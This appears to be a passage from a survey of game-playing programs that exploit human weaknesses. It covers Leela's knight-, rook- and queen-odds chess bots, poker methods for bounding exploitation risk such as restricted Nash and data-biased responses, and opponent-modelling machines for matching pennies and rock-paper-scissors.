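Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, played LeelaKnightOdds in May. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, he planned to play three games, won the first, lost the next two and kept going in the hope of a second win. He lost ten in a row at one point and stopped after 16 games with one win and two draws. His score of 12.5% was well above average, as other players in the world's top 50 had won none of their 80 games against the same version and scored 4%.

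At rook odds Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven. He had White in eight of the 14 games, an advantage that Leela Chess Zero estimates at about 100 Elo in odds chess. Kaufman says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The bot had a faster graphics card by then, though Kaufman thought this helped only a little. Nakamura drew a bullet match against the queen-odds bot.

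Playing without a queen is usually too large a handicap for the engine at longer time limits, but not at bullet. Between November 2024 and January 2025 the queen-odds bot, playing White, won 338 one-minute games against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, drew 50 and lost 58. Uri Blass, who later organised the Jerusalem event, objected in Kaufman's thread on the Benjamin match that bullet is practically a different game from normal chess because it rewards quick mouse movement.

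In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then added one second per move. Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize after a losing first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

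### How Leela wins

In the games Sadler annotates, Leela often gives up a pawn or two on top of the missing knight. It uses its remaining pawns to take space and shut in the opponent's pieces, so that an extra knight or bishop has no useful moves. In one game, Black offered to return the extra piece for a pawn to break the attack. Leela castled instead, kept control of the position, and trapped a rook nine moves later.

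The habit opponents notice most is that Leela avoids exchanges. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to a clearly worse square to keep the pieces on. But Sadler points out that it will swap a piece for one of the opponent's active ones if the pieces left behind are passive.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves* also gives examples of strange pawn structures that Leela reaches in the opening, and suggests that it chooses them because people have little experience of them. This is plausible, but the training could produce the same habit for another reason. An imitation network learns from human games, which contain few such structures, so it may play them badly even if people don't. The odds network would learn to aim for them either way, but would do as well against people as against the imitation network only if people find them equally difficult.

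Leela plays differently when the handicap is very large. In the queen-for-knight games, it often played for a closed position, where opponents could hardly make progress without giving back some material. People then failed to win endgames in which they were only about a piece ahead. Those who did beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average.

The Jerusalem games show how a player can lose the advantage of an extra rook in classical chess. Leela Chess Zero's account of the games describes few obvious blunders. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until the player made a serious error that made the game close, then usually won through the player's further small errors. A master could find most of the decisive tactics with enough time, but there were so many that the player eventually missed one or ran short of time. Kaufman (2026) writes in *Queen for Knight challenge* that an engine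 giving queen odds usually needs a fairly obvious blunder to win.

Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. A score of 97% is therefore less demanding than it sounds, since someone who stays a rook ahead throughout will score highly almost automatically. The losers' scores are more informative, because they suggest that a few poor moves among many good ones were enough to lose.

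People can still fail to win a won endgame against the odds engines. In the sixth game, Navara had an extra knight but was short of time, and Leela drew by stalemate. A regular opponent of the queen-odds bot complains of the same thing in Kaufman's thread on the millionth game.

### Playing against it

Navara's rules and Smerdon's games both point to trading pieces, and the human winners in Jerusalem also simplified into winning endgames. Exchanges increase the relative material advantage and leave the engine fewer ways to set a trap. With only a few enemy pieces left, a person can check almost every reply before moving. Returning material to reach such a position is sometimes worthwhile, though it goes against the instinct of a player who is a queen ahead.

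Preparation helps too. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot had been useful practice. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a player who beat the bot when it started without its king's knight, and later used a 250-year-old gambit to beat it when it started without its queen's knight.

In July 2025 Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2,080, drew five of 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds. In three games that he posted in Kaufman's thread on the Nakamura matches, he locked the pawns across the board and waited. In two of these, he mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela moved its pieces around behind its own lines. One game lasted 125 moves and ended by repetition because Leela couldn't break through.

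Draws by repetition are unusually easy to get because the network forecasts results against an opponent about as strong as the imitation it trained against. Leela will therefore take a draw even against a much weaker player when it is slightly behind. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge noticed that draws were fairly easy to get while Leela was still far behind, although a draw did little to help them win the prize.

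Leela Chess Zero uses this to explain why the bot performed better against stronger players in Jerusalem, at 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall. The draws there do not clearly support this explanation. Leela drew five of 17 games against titled players and three of 14 against the others. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings, which would lower the bot's apparent performance. If the untitled players were the most underrated, this could also contribute to the gap.

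### Blitz and classical

Extra time helps the person far more than it helps Leela, which searches a limited number of positions and moves in a second or two whatever the time limit. In January 2025, Caruana scored 6% in blitz, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated player, scored 56% in classical games.

Kaufman first thought that Nakamura would be about level with the knight-odds bot at 10+5. Another forum user pointed out that a 14–2 score implies a gap of 338 Elo, which seemed a lot to make up with a few more minutes. Kaufman then estimated that tripling the time is worth about 200 Elo. He added that Nakamura had resigned some games early because he only cared about getting another win, and that 13–3 might have been a fairer score. A 13–3 score implies a gap of about 255 Elo, so the extra time would still leave Nakamura a slight underdog, with an expected score of about 42%.

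A larger comparison uses the rook-odds bot:

| Time limit | Opponents | Average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90+30 | Jerusalem players | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

Leela Chess Zero concludes that the difference between blitz and classical play is about 600 Elo, against a usual estimate of 500, and that odds games therefore widen the gap. The extra 100 is doubtful because the two groups differ by about 550 rating points, and the bot's performance tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem gives a difference of 492, close to the usual 500. This suggests that most of the benefit people get from longer games against Leela is the same as they would get against any opponent.

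The chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued in the *Queen for Knight challenge* thread that bullet and blitz prove nothing, because players too easily overlook something simple, and he wanted games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster in a 3+1 game plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with 30+10, so a blitz result also indicates how the bot would do against a weaker player with more time. The Jerusalem games partly support him. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that a classical match would be even against an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

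### How much of the score is exploitation

In these games, Leela and an ordinary engine at the same odds both score only when their human opponents make mistakes. The relevant measure is how many more points Leela scores than the ordinary engine against the same kind of opponent.

A position that Blass posted before Leela's match with the grandmaster Awonder Liang illustrates the difference. Black is in check and can either move the king, which allows a brilliant forced mate, or give up a rook. Ordinary engines give up the rook, as the Soviet program Kaissa did in the original game. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, was among those who preferred the king move, arguing that giving up the rook is like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

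The best comparison for Leela in actual play is Komodo Dragon. Kaufman described Dragon's performance at knight odds as far below Lenderman's level. Leela beat Lenderman 15–3 at the same time limit as Dragon's matches, which puts it about 280 Elo above him. The gap between the two engines is therefore probably well over 300 Elo, which is large even allowing for the informality of the Lenderman games. Leela's general strength can hardly explain the gap, because Dragon was a top engine in normal chess.

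Leela's own progress is similar. At knight-odds blitz it went from 147 Elo below Navara in March 2024 to 338 above Nakamura in May 2025, a rise of almost 500. Some of that is because Navara had studied for his match, while Nakamura talked to viewers as he played, but most of it probably came from the trained networks. The developers estimate that search-contempt, which the bots adopted a month after Caruana played his nine games, added another 100 to 200 Elo. The 50 Elo that the queen-odds bot gained from a larger network in December 2025 may be ordinary playing strength.

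Some of the improvement also came directly from games against people rather than from imitations of human play. According to Naphth, Kaufman's opening book for the knight-odds bot draws on both how openings have performed against people and how the network rates them.

None of these results shows whether the engines exploit people or are simply good at playing a piece down. The closest evidence comes from an accident in July 2025, when Kaufman put a new rook-odds network into the queen-odds bot because the network did well against other bots. It did very badly against people, and weak players who had never beaten the normal bot began to win. Restrepo got his second bullet win in 9,089 games. Another player noticed that the bot had suddenly started allowing piece exchanges. Kaufman restored the old network within about a day.

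The same network was easily beating people at two-knight odds, including a strong FIDE master (the title below international master) by 31.5–3.5. Kaufman could not explain why it did well against bots at queen odds but badly against people. The most likely reason is that the bots did not exchange pieces as purposefully as people do when they are a queen ahead, so the network's tendency to trade did little harm to its results in testing.

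Before Komodo Dragon's 2022 match with the grandmaster Ben Finegold, Kaufman chose the engine's standard search over its tree search, partly because the tree search did worse against "simulated humans" (Kaufman, 2022, *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*). After the match he was convinced that this had been the wrong choice.

A direct measurement would need the same people to play an ordinary engine and an odds bot at the same handicap without knowing which was which, and nobody seems to have done this.

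### The quality of the online data

By December 2025 Leela's odds bots had played over a million games, but nearly all of them were casual. People try out openings, play while distracted, and resign when they lose interest, which raises the bot's score. The choice of handicap raises it too, because someone who wins regularly at queen odds tends to move on to rook odds, and the people who stay are the ones who keep losing. The 92% that Leela had scored in the month before the Navara match was therefore a poor guide to how a motivated grandmaster would do.

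Other effects favour people. Regular opponents learn the bot's habits over many games. On a queen-odds leaderboard from May 2025 that Restrepo posted in Kaufman's Nakamura thread, seven of the top hundred had played more than 1,000 games, and Restrepo had played 4,901. The grandmaster David Paravyan needed well over a hundred blitz games to beat the knight-odds bot once. Reporting only that win would be misleading, and so would counting each of these games as if a different person had played it. At one of the larger handicaps, a single player with more than a thousand games visibly distorts the win rate for all players rated 1400 to 1499.

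Prize challenges select for the best run among many attempts. Xiong's 20–14 was the most successful entrant's result, so it is weak evidence of how a typical grandmaster would do. The same applies to the two-knights challenge that opened on 21 March 2026, because its prize goes to the first titled player with a plus score that includes at least ten wins. Its time limit is 3+0, and the organisers expected that only a player of roughly Xiong's class would win the prize.

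Even formal matches can be hard to compare. In Liang's December 2024 match, the time limit could change after each pair of games, and the first player to win six games took the match (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang*, 2024).

Ratings are hard to compare because each site has its own scale. From the same queen-for-knight games at 3+1, Leela's performance rating was 2582 on the international blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's.

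A person who secretly uses an engine will easily beat Leela at these odds, and Kaufman says such cheating is much harder to detect in long games than in blitz. That is one reason he offers prizes for blitz, even though longer games would answer Whittington's objection.

The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems. The players met at a chess club, mostly used real boards, and could win money for draws as well as wins, and the organisers could rule out engine help. But the sample was only 31 games, and if they are treated as independent, the margin of error on Leela's 71% score is about 13 percentage points either way. That puts its rook-odds performance between about 2220 and 2450.

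## Limiting the risk of exploitation: methods from poker

In theory, a chess engine that starts without its queen risks nothing by playing for mistakes, because correct play would beat it anyway. Poker players start on equal terms, so a program that departs from equilibrium play to profit from a weak opponent can lose money it would otherwise have kept. Poker researchers have developed ways to measure and limit this risk.

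Most of this work concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. At each stage a player can fold and give up the hand, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise it. The rules fix the size of each bet in limit poker, and the players choose it in no-limit poker. Because players can't see each other's cards, they have to bluff sometimes, and an equilibrium strategy specifies how often.

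### Beating experts without modelling them

Equilibrium play has been enough to beat the best human players. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days and won. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that it first computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, then worked out the later betting rounds in more detail as each hand was played. It used no records of human play, but it noted which of the professionals' bets were missing from its simplified game and computed equilibrium replies to some of them. These additions repaired gaps in its own strategy, and it did not try to exploit weaknesses in its opponents' play.

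Its play differed from theirs in some ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its aggressive "overbets", which were not part of top-level poker at the time.

Pluribus, a later program by the same two researchers, beat professionals at poker with more than two players. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists it with Libratus among the programs that approximate an equilibrium and treat each hand separately. An equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against several opponents, so theory alone could not have predicted Pluribus's success.

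A more recent example comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he played the 20 games over three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos does estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are, but it learned to do so from self-play, so its estimates are in effect based on how it would arrange the pieces itself.

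*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### The money left on the table

An equilibrium strategy profits only from moves that lose money against it, so it gains nothing from many bad habits. Kuhn poker, a tiny game that researchers use for testing, provides an example. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet another chip or pass. The second can call or fold after a bet, and bet or pass after a pass. In equilibrium, the second player calls a bet with the queen one time in three and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

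Suppose the first player bets with every jack and every king. This is far too much bluffing, but a second player using the equilibrium strategy still wins only 1/18 a hand on average, because the bluffs that succeed make up for those that fail. By always calling with the queen, the second player would win 5/18 a hand. But if the first player then stops bluffing, always calling with the queen loses 1/18 a hand.

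Other errors, such as folding the king, lose money against anyone who plays sensibly. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011) write in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that in complex games even experienced people often make moves that are never right. Equilibrium programs probably win money from people through these mistakes.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much a player can gain and lose by trying to exploit an opponent in limit hold'em. They count winnings in millibets, thousandths of the smaller bet size, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. Their approximate equilibrium strategy won 93 millibets a hand from a very weak program called A60, while a strategy designed to exploit A60 won 2,170. The exploiting strategy lost to all seven other programs tested,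 by between 305 and 701 millibets a hand.

Some competitions reward exploitation. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes an event at the annual computer poker competition that ranked programs by their total winnings. In two successive years, the winning program lost to some of its rivals but won enough from the weakest to finish first.

### The restricted Nash response

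Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise for a player who has a model of the opponent but does not fully trust it. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model, $\tau_m$, with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever would hurt most. The restricted Nash response is the best strategy under that assumption:

$$\max_{\sigma}\left[\,p\,u(\sigma,\tau_m) + (1-p)\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)\right]$$

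At $p = 0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ a best response to the model.

Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent, who plays rock half the time. Against this model, paper earns 0.25 a game, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Starting from uniform play, the player can move an amount $x$ of probability from scissors to paper. This gains $x/2$ against the model and risks losing $x$ against an opponent who has changed strategy. It is worthwhile if

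$$p \times \frac{x}{2} > (1-p)\times x$$

which holds when $p$ is above 2/3. Once the player has stopped playing scissors, any further probability $y$ has to come from rock. That gains only $y/4$ and risks another $2y$, because against scissors the player replaces a win with a loss. It is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 8/9.

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Rock / paper / scissors | Gain against the model | Worst-case loss |
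|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

A simpler compromise is to play paper a third of the time and choose uniformly the rest of the time. The worst-case loss is again 0.333, but the gain is only 0.083, half as much. This player still chooses scissors, the worst choice against the model, in two games out of nine.

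In any two-player zero-sum game, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can score more against the model than the restricted response. Such a strategy would have a higher total in the formula, but the restricted response has the highest possible total.

Donkers's mixture of opponent types, from the work on search, also gave some weight to a strong opponent, but that opponent played as the program itself would. In the restricted response, the strong opponent plays the most damaging strategy available, which is why the method controls the possible loss.

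### Results in Texas hold'em

To build each model, Johanson and colleagues typically had the target program play five million hands against a simple program that called or raised at random. They counted the target's actions in each situation, then computed both a best response and a restricted response, choosing $p$ so that the restricted response was exploitable for about 100 millibets a hand. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand against five of the seven targets.

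| Target | Equilibrium strategy | Restricted response | Best response to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

The restricted response gave up most of the possible profit against the two very weak programs and little against the last two. It did better against S1239 than the best response did, probably because the best response was tuned to a model with errors.

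The restricted responses were also much safer than the best responses against opponents they weren't designed to beat. Their averages across all eight programs in the tournament ranged from 43 to 78 millibets a hand, compared with 56 for the equilibrium strategy and −148 to 3 for the best responses. A restricted response is therefore not much better than equilibrium play unless the player has some idea which opponent it faces.

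Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched between four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In matches of 1,000 hands, it won more than the equilibrium strategy did against two competition programs that had not been used in its design. Several programs apparently shared some of the weaknesses it had learned to exploit.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

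Using a single value of $p$ treats every part of the model as equally reliable, but a program may have seen an opponent's first bet thousands of times and a particular late decision only once. Johanson and Bowling found that this causes three problems. Raising $p$ could improve results against the model while making them worse against the real opponent. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, the restricted response could do worse than equilibrium play. The observations also had to come from games against a program that never folded. Records of the opponent playing against itself were useless because they contained nothing about the situations it avoided, and for those the model predicted a call by default.

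Their data-biased response sets a separate probability for each decision point $I$. One version uses

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{n_I + s}$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act there. With $s = 1$ and $p_{\max} = 1$, the program gives the model no weight before the first observation, half after one and 90% after nine. This is equivalent to letting an adversary add $s$ imaginary observations of its choice to the real ones at every decision point.

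In tests, this removed all three problems. With a hundred observed hands, it earned very little profit but added very little risk. Records of self-play also became usable.

The opponent in these tests was a version of Orange, a deliberately aggressive program whose design is a poker equivalent of contempt. Orange plays a strategy computed for an altered game in which the winner of each hand receives 7% more than usual and the loser pays the normal amount. This made it exploitable for 28 millibets a hand in the simplified version of normal poker that Johanson and Bowling used.

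### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted and data-biased responses both accept an expected loss against the worst opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a program can sometimes exploit an opponent without giving up the guarantee for the match as a whole, although they had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the method. The program keeps an account, $k$, of the opponent's "gifts", which starts at zero and changes after each hand:

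$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t,\tau_t) - v^*$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the program's strategy in hand $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with the cards and actions the program saw. The account therefore grows when the opponent makes a real error, but not when the program is merely lucky with the cards. In one version of the method, the program plays a best response to its model of the opponent if that response's exploitability is at most $k$, and an equilibrium strategy otherwise.

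In Kuhn poker, the first player makes such an error by betting with the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. Against the equilibrium strategy, this habit loses an average of 1/18 of a chip a hand. Always calling with the queen is exploitable for 1/9 of a chip, so after seeing the error twice, the program can risk that strategy for one hand. If the first player bluffs with every jack, the amount the program can risk does not increase, however obvious the habit is.

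In rock-paper-scissors, no choice by the opponent loses anything on average against uniform play, so the program never builds up expected winnings to risk and never departs from uniform play. It would not have exploited any of the 210 people whose choices failed Ganzfried's test of random order. Strict safety thus prevents the program from taking advantage of some of the habits that are easiest to exploit.

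Another problem for the method in full-size poker is that programs can only approximate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini replace the game's value in the formula with the worst-case result of the program's own starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes a looser standard of safety because practical strategies are already somewhat exploitable.

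### Checking each strategy before playing it

The newest of these methods, which Li and Huang published in July 2026, calculates the risk of each strategy just before using it. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds.

The program sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 kinds of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole confidence interval for it lies more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. Its model of the opponent then uses the end of the interval nearest the equilibrium frequency. If equilibrium play raises 20% of the time and the opponent's interval runs from 35% to 65%, the modelled opponent raises 35% of the time.

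The program uses this cautious model to compute data-biased responses with different values of $p$. It calculates the exact exploitability of each complete strategy and plays only those within a set limit, 0.15 chips a hand in the main test. The exploitability calculation doesn't use the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the profit but can't push the risk over the limit.

Li and Huang tested this against 24 scripted opponents, playing 800 hands against each. Half played an equilibrium strategy with one or two isolated blunders. The other half deviated slightly in many places, as Li and Huang say people naturally do. The gains below are in chips per hand, averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

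| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | No limit |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays an equilibrium strategy until small trials have confirmed a profit, then switches to a full best response. Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as this rule, but the rule was a weak baseline. The older data-biased response gained only 8% less than Li and Huang's method and also happened to stay within the exploitability limit. In a smaller test with $p$ fixed at 0.7, though, the data-biased response reached an exploitability of 0.248. Since the extra profit is small, the main benefit of Li and Huang's method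 is that it enforces the limit.

Playing a best response in half of the hands is a compromise like the simple mixture in rock-paper-scissors. Using the same model, it earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method, but its risk was nearly 14 times the permitted level.

The budget also protects the program against deception. One test opponent played badly at first, then switched to a best response once the program had begun to exploit it. The program lost 1.25 chips per hand to this opponent without a budget and 0.009 with one. In 36,000 hands of such tests across three small games, the program never lost more than its calculated limit, apart from small numerical errors.

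However, detection is slow. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference takes about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. In the main test, the program departed from equilibrium play against only two of the 12 opponents whose own deviations were small and scattered. In a separate series with a different statistical test, it departed from equilibrium against one of these opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

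A larger version of Leduc with ten cards was even harder. After 5,000 hands, the program had confirmed weaknesses in four of 12 opponents and gained an average of 0.007 chips a hand, compared with the 0.38 it would have gained with perfect knowledge. Three other opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, but the program gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

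Li and Huang's program calculates exploitability by searching the whole game tree, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc. In full-size poker it would have to approximate exploitability, because limit hold'em has roughly 10<sup>18</sup> states and no-limit hold'em is far larger.

### Learning to recognise weak players

AlphaExploitem, published in May 2026, learns to exploit opponents through practice and sets no limit on its own risk of being exploited. It extends AlphaHoldem, a program that learned poker by playing against a league of its own earlier versions. Murgoci and colleagues added a network that processes every previous hand against the current opponent. They also included weak, hand-coded players in the training so that the program could learn how to respond to different patterns of past play.

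In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds a hand from these weak players, compared with 0.5 for a version trained only against the league. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) In Kuhn poker the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the Leduc program, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54, so about half of its winnings depended on information about the particular opponent. The program did equally well against 12 weak players that were not used in training, but these were mostly variations on the types that were.

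Those types come from poker players' vocabulary. The "maniac" raises 95% of the time, the "calling station" always calls, and the "rock" folds most weak hands. The researchers wrote them as tables of probabilities, and these caricatures contain a little knowledge about people. None of them reacts to what AlphaExploitem does.

To check that the program had not become unsafe, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium strategy, and in Leduc it nearly broke even. This is weak evidence of safety, because always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, even though it is easy to exploit.

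### The missing tests against people

Neither Li and Huang nor Murgoci and colleagues tested their programs against people. The earlier experiments with restricted and data-biased responses also used computer opponents, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of any of these methods against human poker players. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) describes the success of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited" so far.

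Orange was one of the University of Alberta programs that played two professionals in the First Man-Machine Poker Championship in 2007. But its aggression was a fixed part of its design, so its games provide little evidence about the value of modelling an opponent.

One obstacle is luck, since Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about 6,000 millibets. Each professional played Libratus for 30,000 hands on average, and over that many hands of limit poker the margin of error would be about 70 millibets a hand either way. The restricted response won only 49 millibets more than equilibrium play against PsOpti4. Luck could easily hide a gain that small in a match of that length, which would take a person weeks to play.

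The methods also need a lot of data about the opponent, and a person may change strategy while the program collects it. A program could start with a general model of human play, built from records of many players, and adjust it to the individual. The chess imitations provide such a model for Leela's odds networks, but the models in these poker experiments all came from other programs or scripts.

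## Systems built on human data in guessing games and Diplomacy

Engineers have tested opponent models on people in simple guessing games since the 1950s. Equilibrium play earns nothing on average in these games, so a program that keeps winning must have found a pattern in its opponents' choices.

### The mind-reading machines

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine from electrical relays to play the matching side. In the abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he wrote that a machine that could adapt to changing conditions might be useful to the telephone industry, whose customers' needs keep changing.

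*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine worked. Before each play, the machine classified the situation as one of eight, based on whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, it kept a counter that rose by one when repeating its choice would have won and fell by one when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so older plays soon lost their influence.

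The machine also stored the results of its last two plays in each situation, which determined how often it followed the counter. If it had won both, it always followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with a probability of 75%, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. Anyone who learned to beat the machine in one situation therefore soon faced random play there. This is a crude version of the safeguard that poker researchers later built into restricted responses.

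Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. Random guessing would have won about 4,900 and would almost never have won 320 more than that.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. In a memo quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), he wrote that it "looks for certain types of patterns in the behavior of its human opponent". The machine used the same eight situations, but from the person's side, and remembered only what the person had done the last two times each came up.

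Suppose a person loses, repeats the same choice and loses again. If the person switched after both of the last two such sequences, the machine predicts another switch. For example, if the person has just chosen heads, it predicts tails and plays tails. If the person switched once and repeated once, the machine plays at random.

The engineers connected the two machines for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software and ran ten matches of 200 plays. Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. But Hagelbarger's machine had patterns in its own play, so beating it doesn't show that Shannon's was better at predicting people.

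The only general knowledge about people in either machine was the designers' choice of which situations to track. The rest came from the opponent's choices during play.

### Rock-paper-scissors for money

A modern program can track much longer patterns. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines five simple models, with memory lengths from one to five. The model with memory length three, for example, takes the person's last three choices and predicts the next one from what the person did after the same sequence earlier. In each round, the program plays the move from whichever model would have scored best over the previous five rounds.

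The researchers recruited 52 students, who each played 300 rounds and knew that their opponent was a program. The students earned money for wins and ties, and would have averaged 50 yuan by playing randomly. The program finished ahead of more than 95% of them. Against the 41 students who faced this version, it won an average of 37 more rounds than it lost. The other 11 faced a version with ten models, which won an average of 36 more than it lost. The most predictable student won 47 rounds and lost 198.

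Most of this gain came from the order of the choices. On average, the students chose rock 106.6 times, scissors 97.1 times and paper 96.3 times. Against those frequencies, a player who always chose paper would win only 9.5 more rounds than they lost. Some students must have had stronger preferences than the average, but the comparison is consistent with Ganzfried's finding that most of what is predictable about people can't be found by counting their choices.

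Switching between models may have helped less than the design suggests. Wang and colleagues list what each of the ten models would have scored alone against the 11 students who faced all ten. The model with a memory length of four would have finished 48 rounds ahead, compared with 36 for the combination. The comparison is unfair, though, because the students were reacting to the combined program and might have adapted to a single model.

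### Which habits people can break

An opponent who notices the exploitation can change strategy. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) tested how well people do this. They assigned 194 undergraduates to eight bots for 300 rounds each and told them nothing about their opponents. Each bot looked for one kind of pattern and played whatever would beat the player's most likely next choice.

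| Counts the bot kept | Example of a pattern it tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How often the person repeats a choice | People beat both bots |
| 9 | What the person does after a win, a loss or a tie | People beat one bot and were about even with two |
| 27 | What the person chooses after each pair of earlier choices | All three bots beat people |

Against the two simplest bots, 39 of 47 students came out ahead. With random play they would only have broken even, so they must have learned to predict the bots. A bot that always plays the best response to its counts is predictable, and an opponent who works out what it is counting can exploit it. With 27 counts, this was too hard for most people. Only eight of the 46 students who faced the two most successful bots broke even or better.

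The most widely studied habit in rock-paper-scissors is to repeat a choice that won and change one that lost, according to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*. The bot that would have exploited this habit only broke even. People can apparently suppress the habit when it starts to make them lose.

The bots did best with the patterns that people show most strongly when they play each other, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight patterns. Brockbank and Vul connect the failures with how much a person would have to remember, but note that difficulty reasoning about a complicated pattern could explain them equally well.

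Their follow-up, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), found a similar limit when people had to detect fixed patterns in the bots' play. People may never think of the right pattern, or they may think of it and fail to confirm it. To try to separate these possibilities, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) uses an agent built on a language model that proposes and tests explanations of its opponent's play.

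Exploitation can also make people less predictable. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), nine people played 108 matches against each other. When one player responded more strongly to the choice their opponent had recently favoured, the opponent's later choices tended to become more varied. A few players also produced more complex sequences against people than anyone did against a random number generator. With so few participants, these results are suggestive at best.

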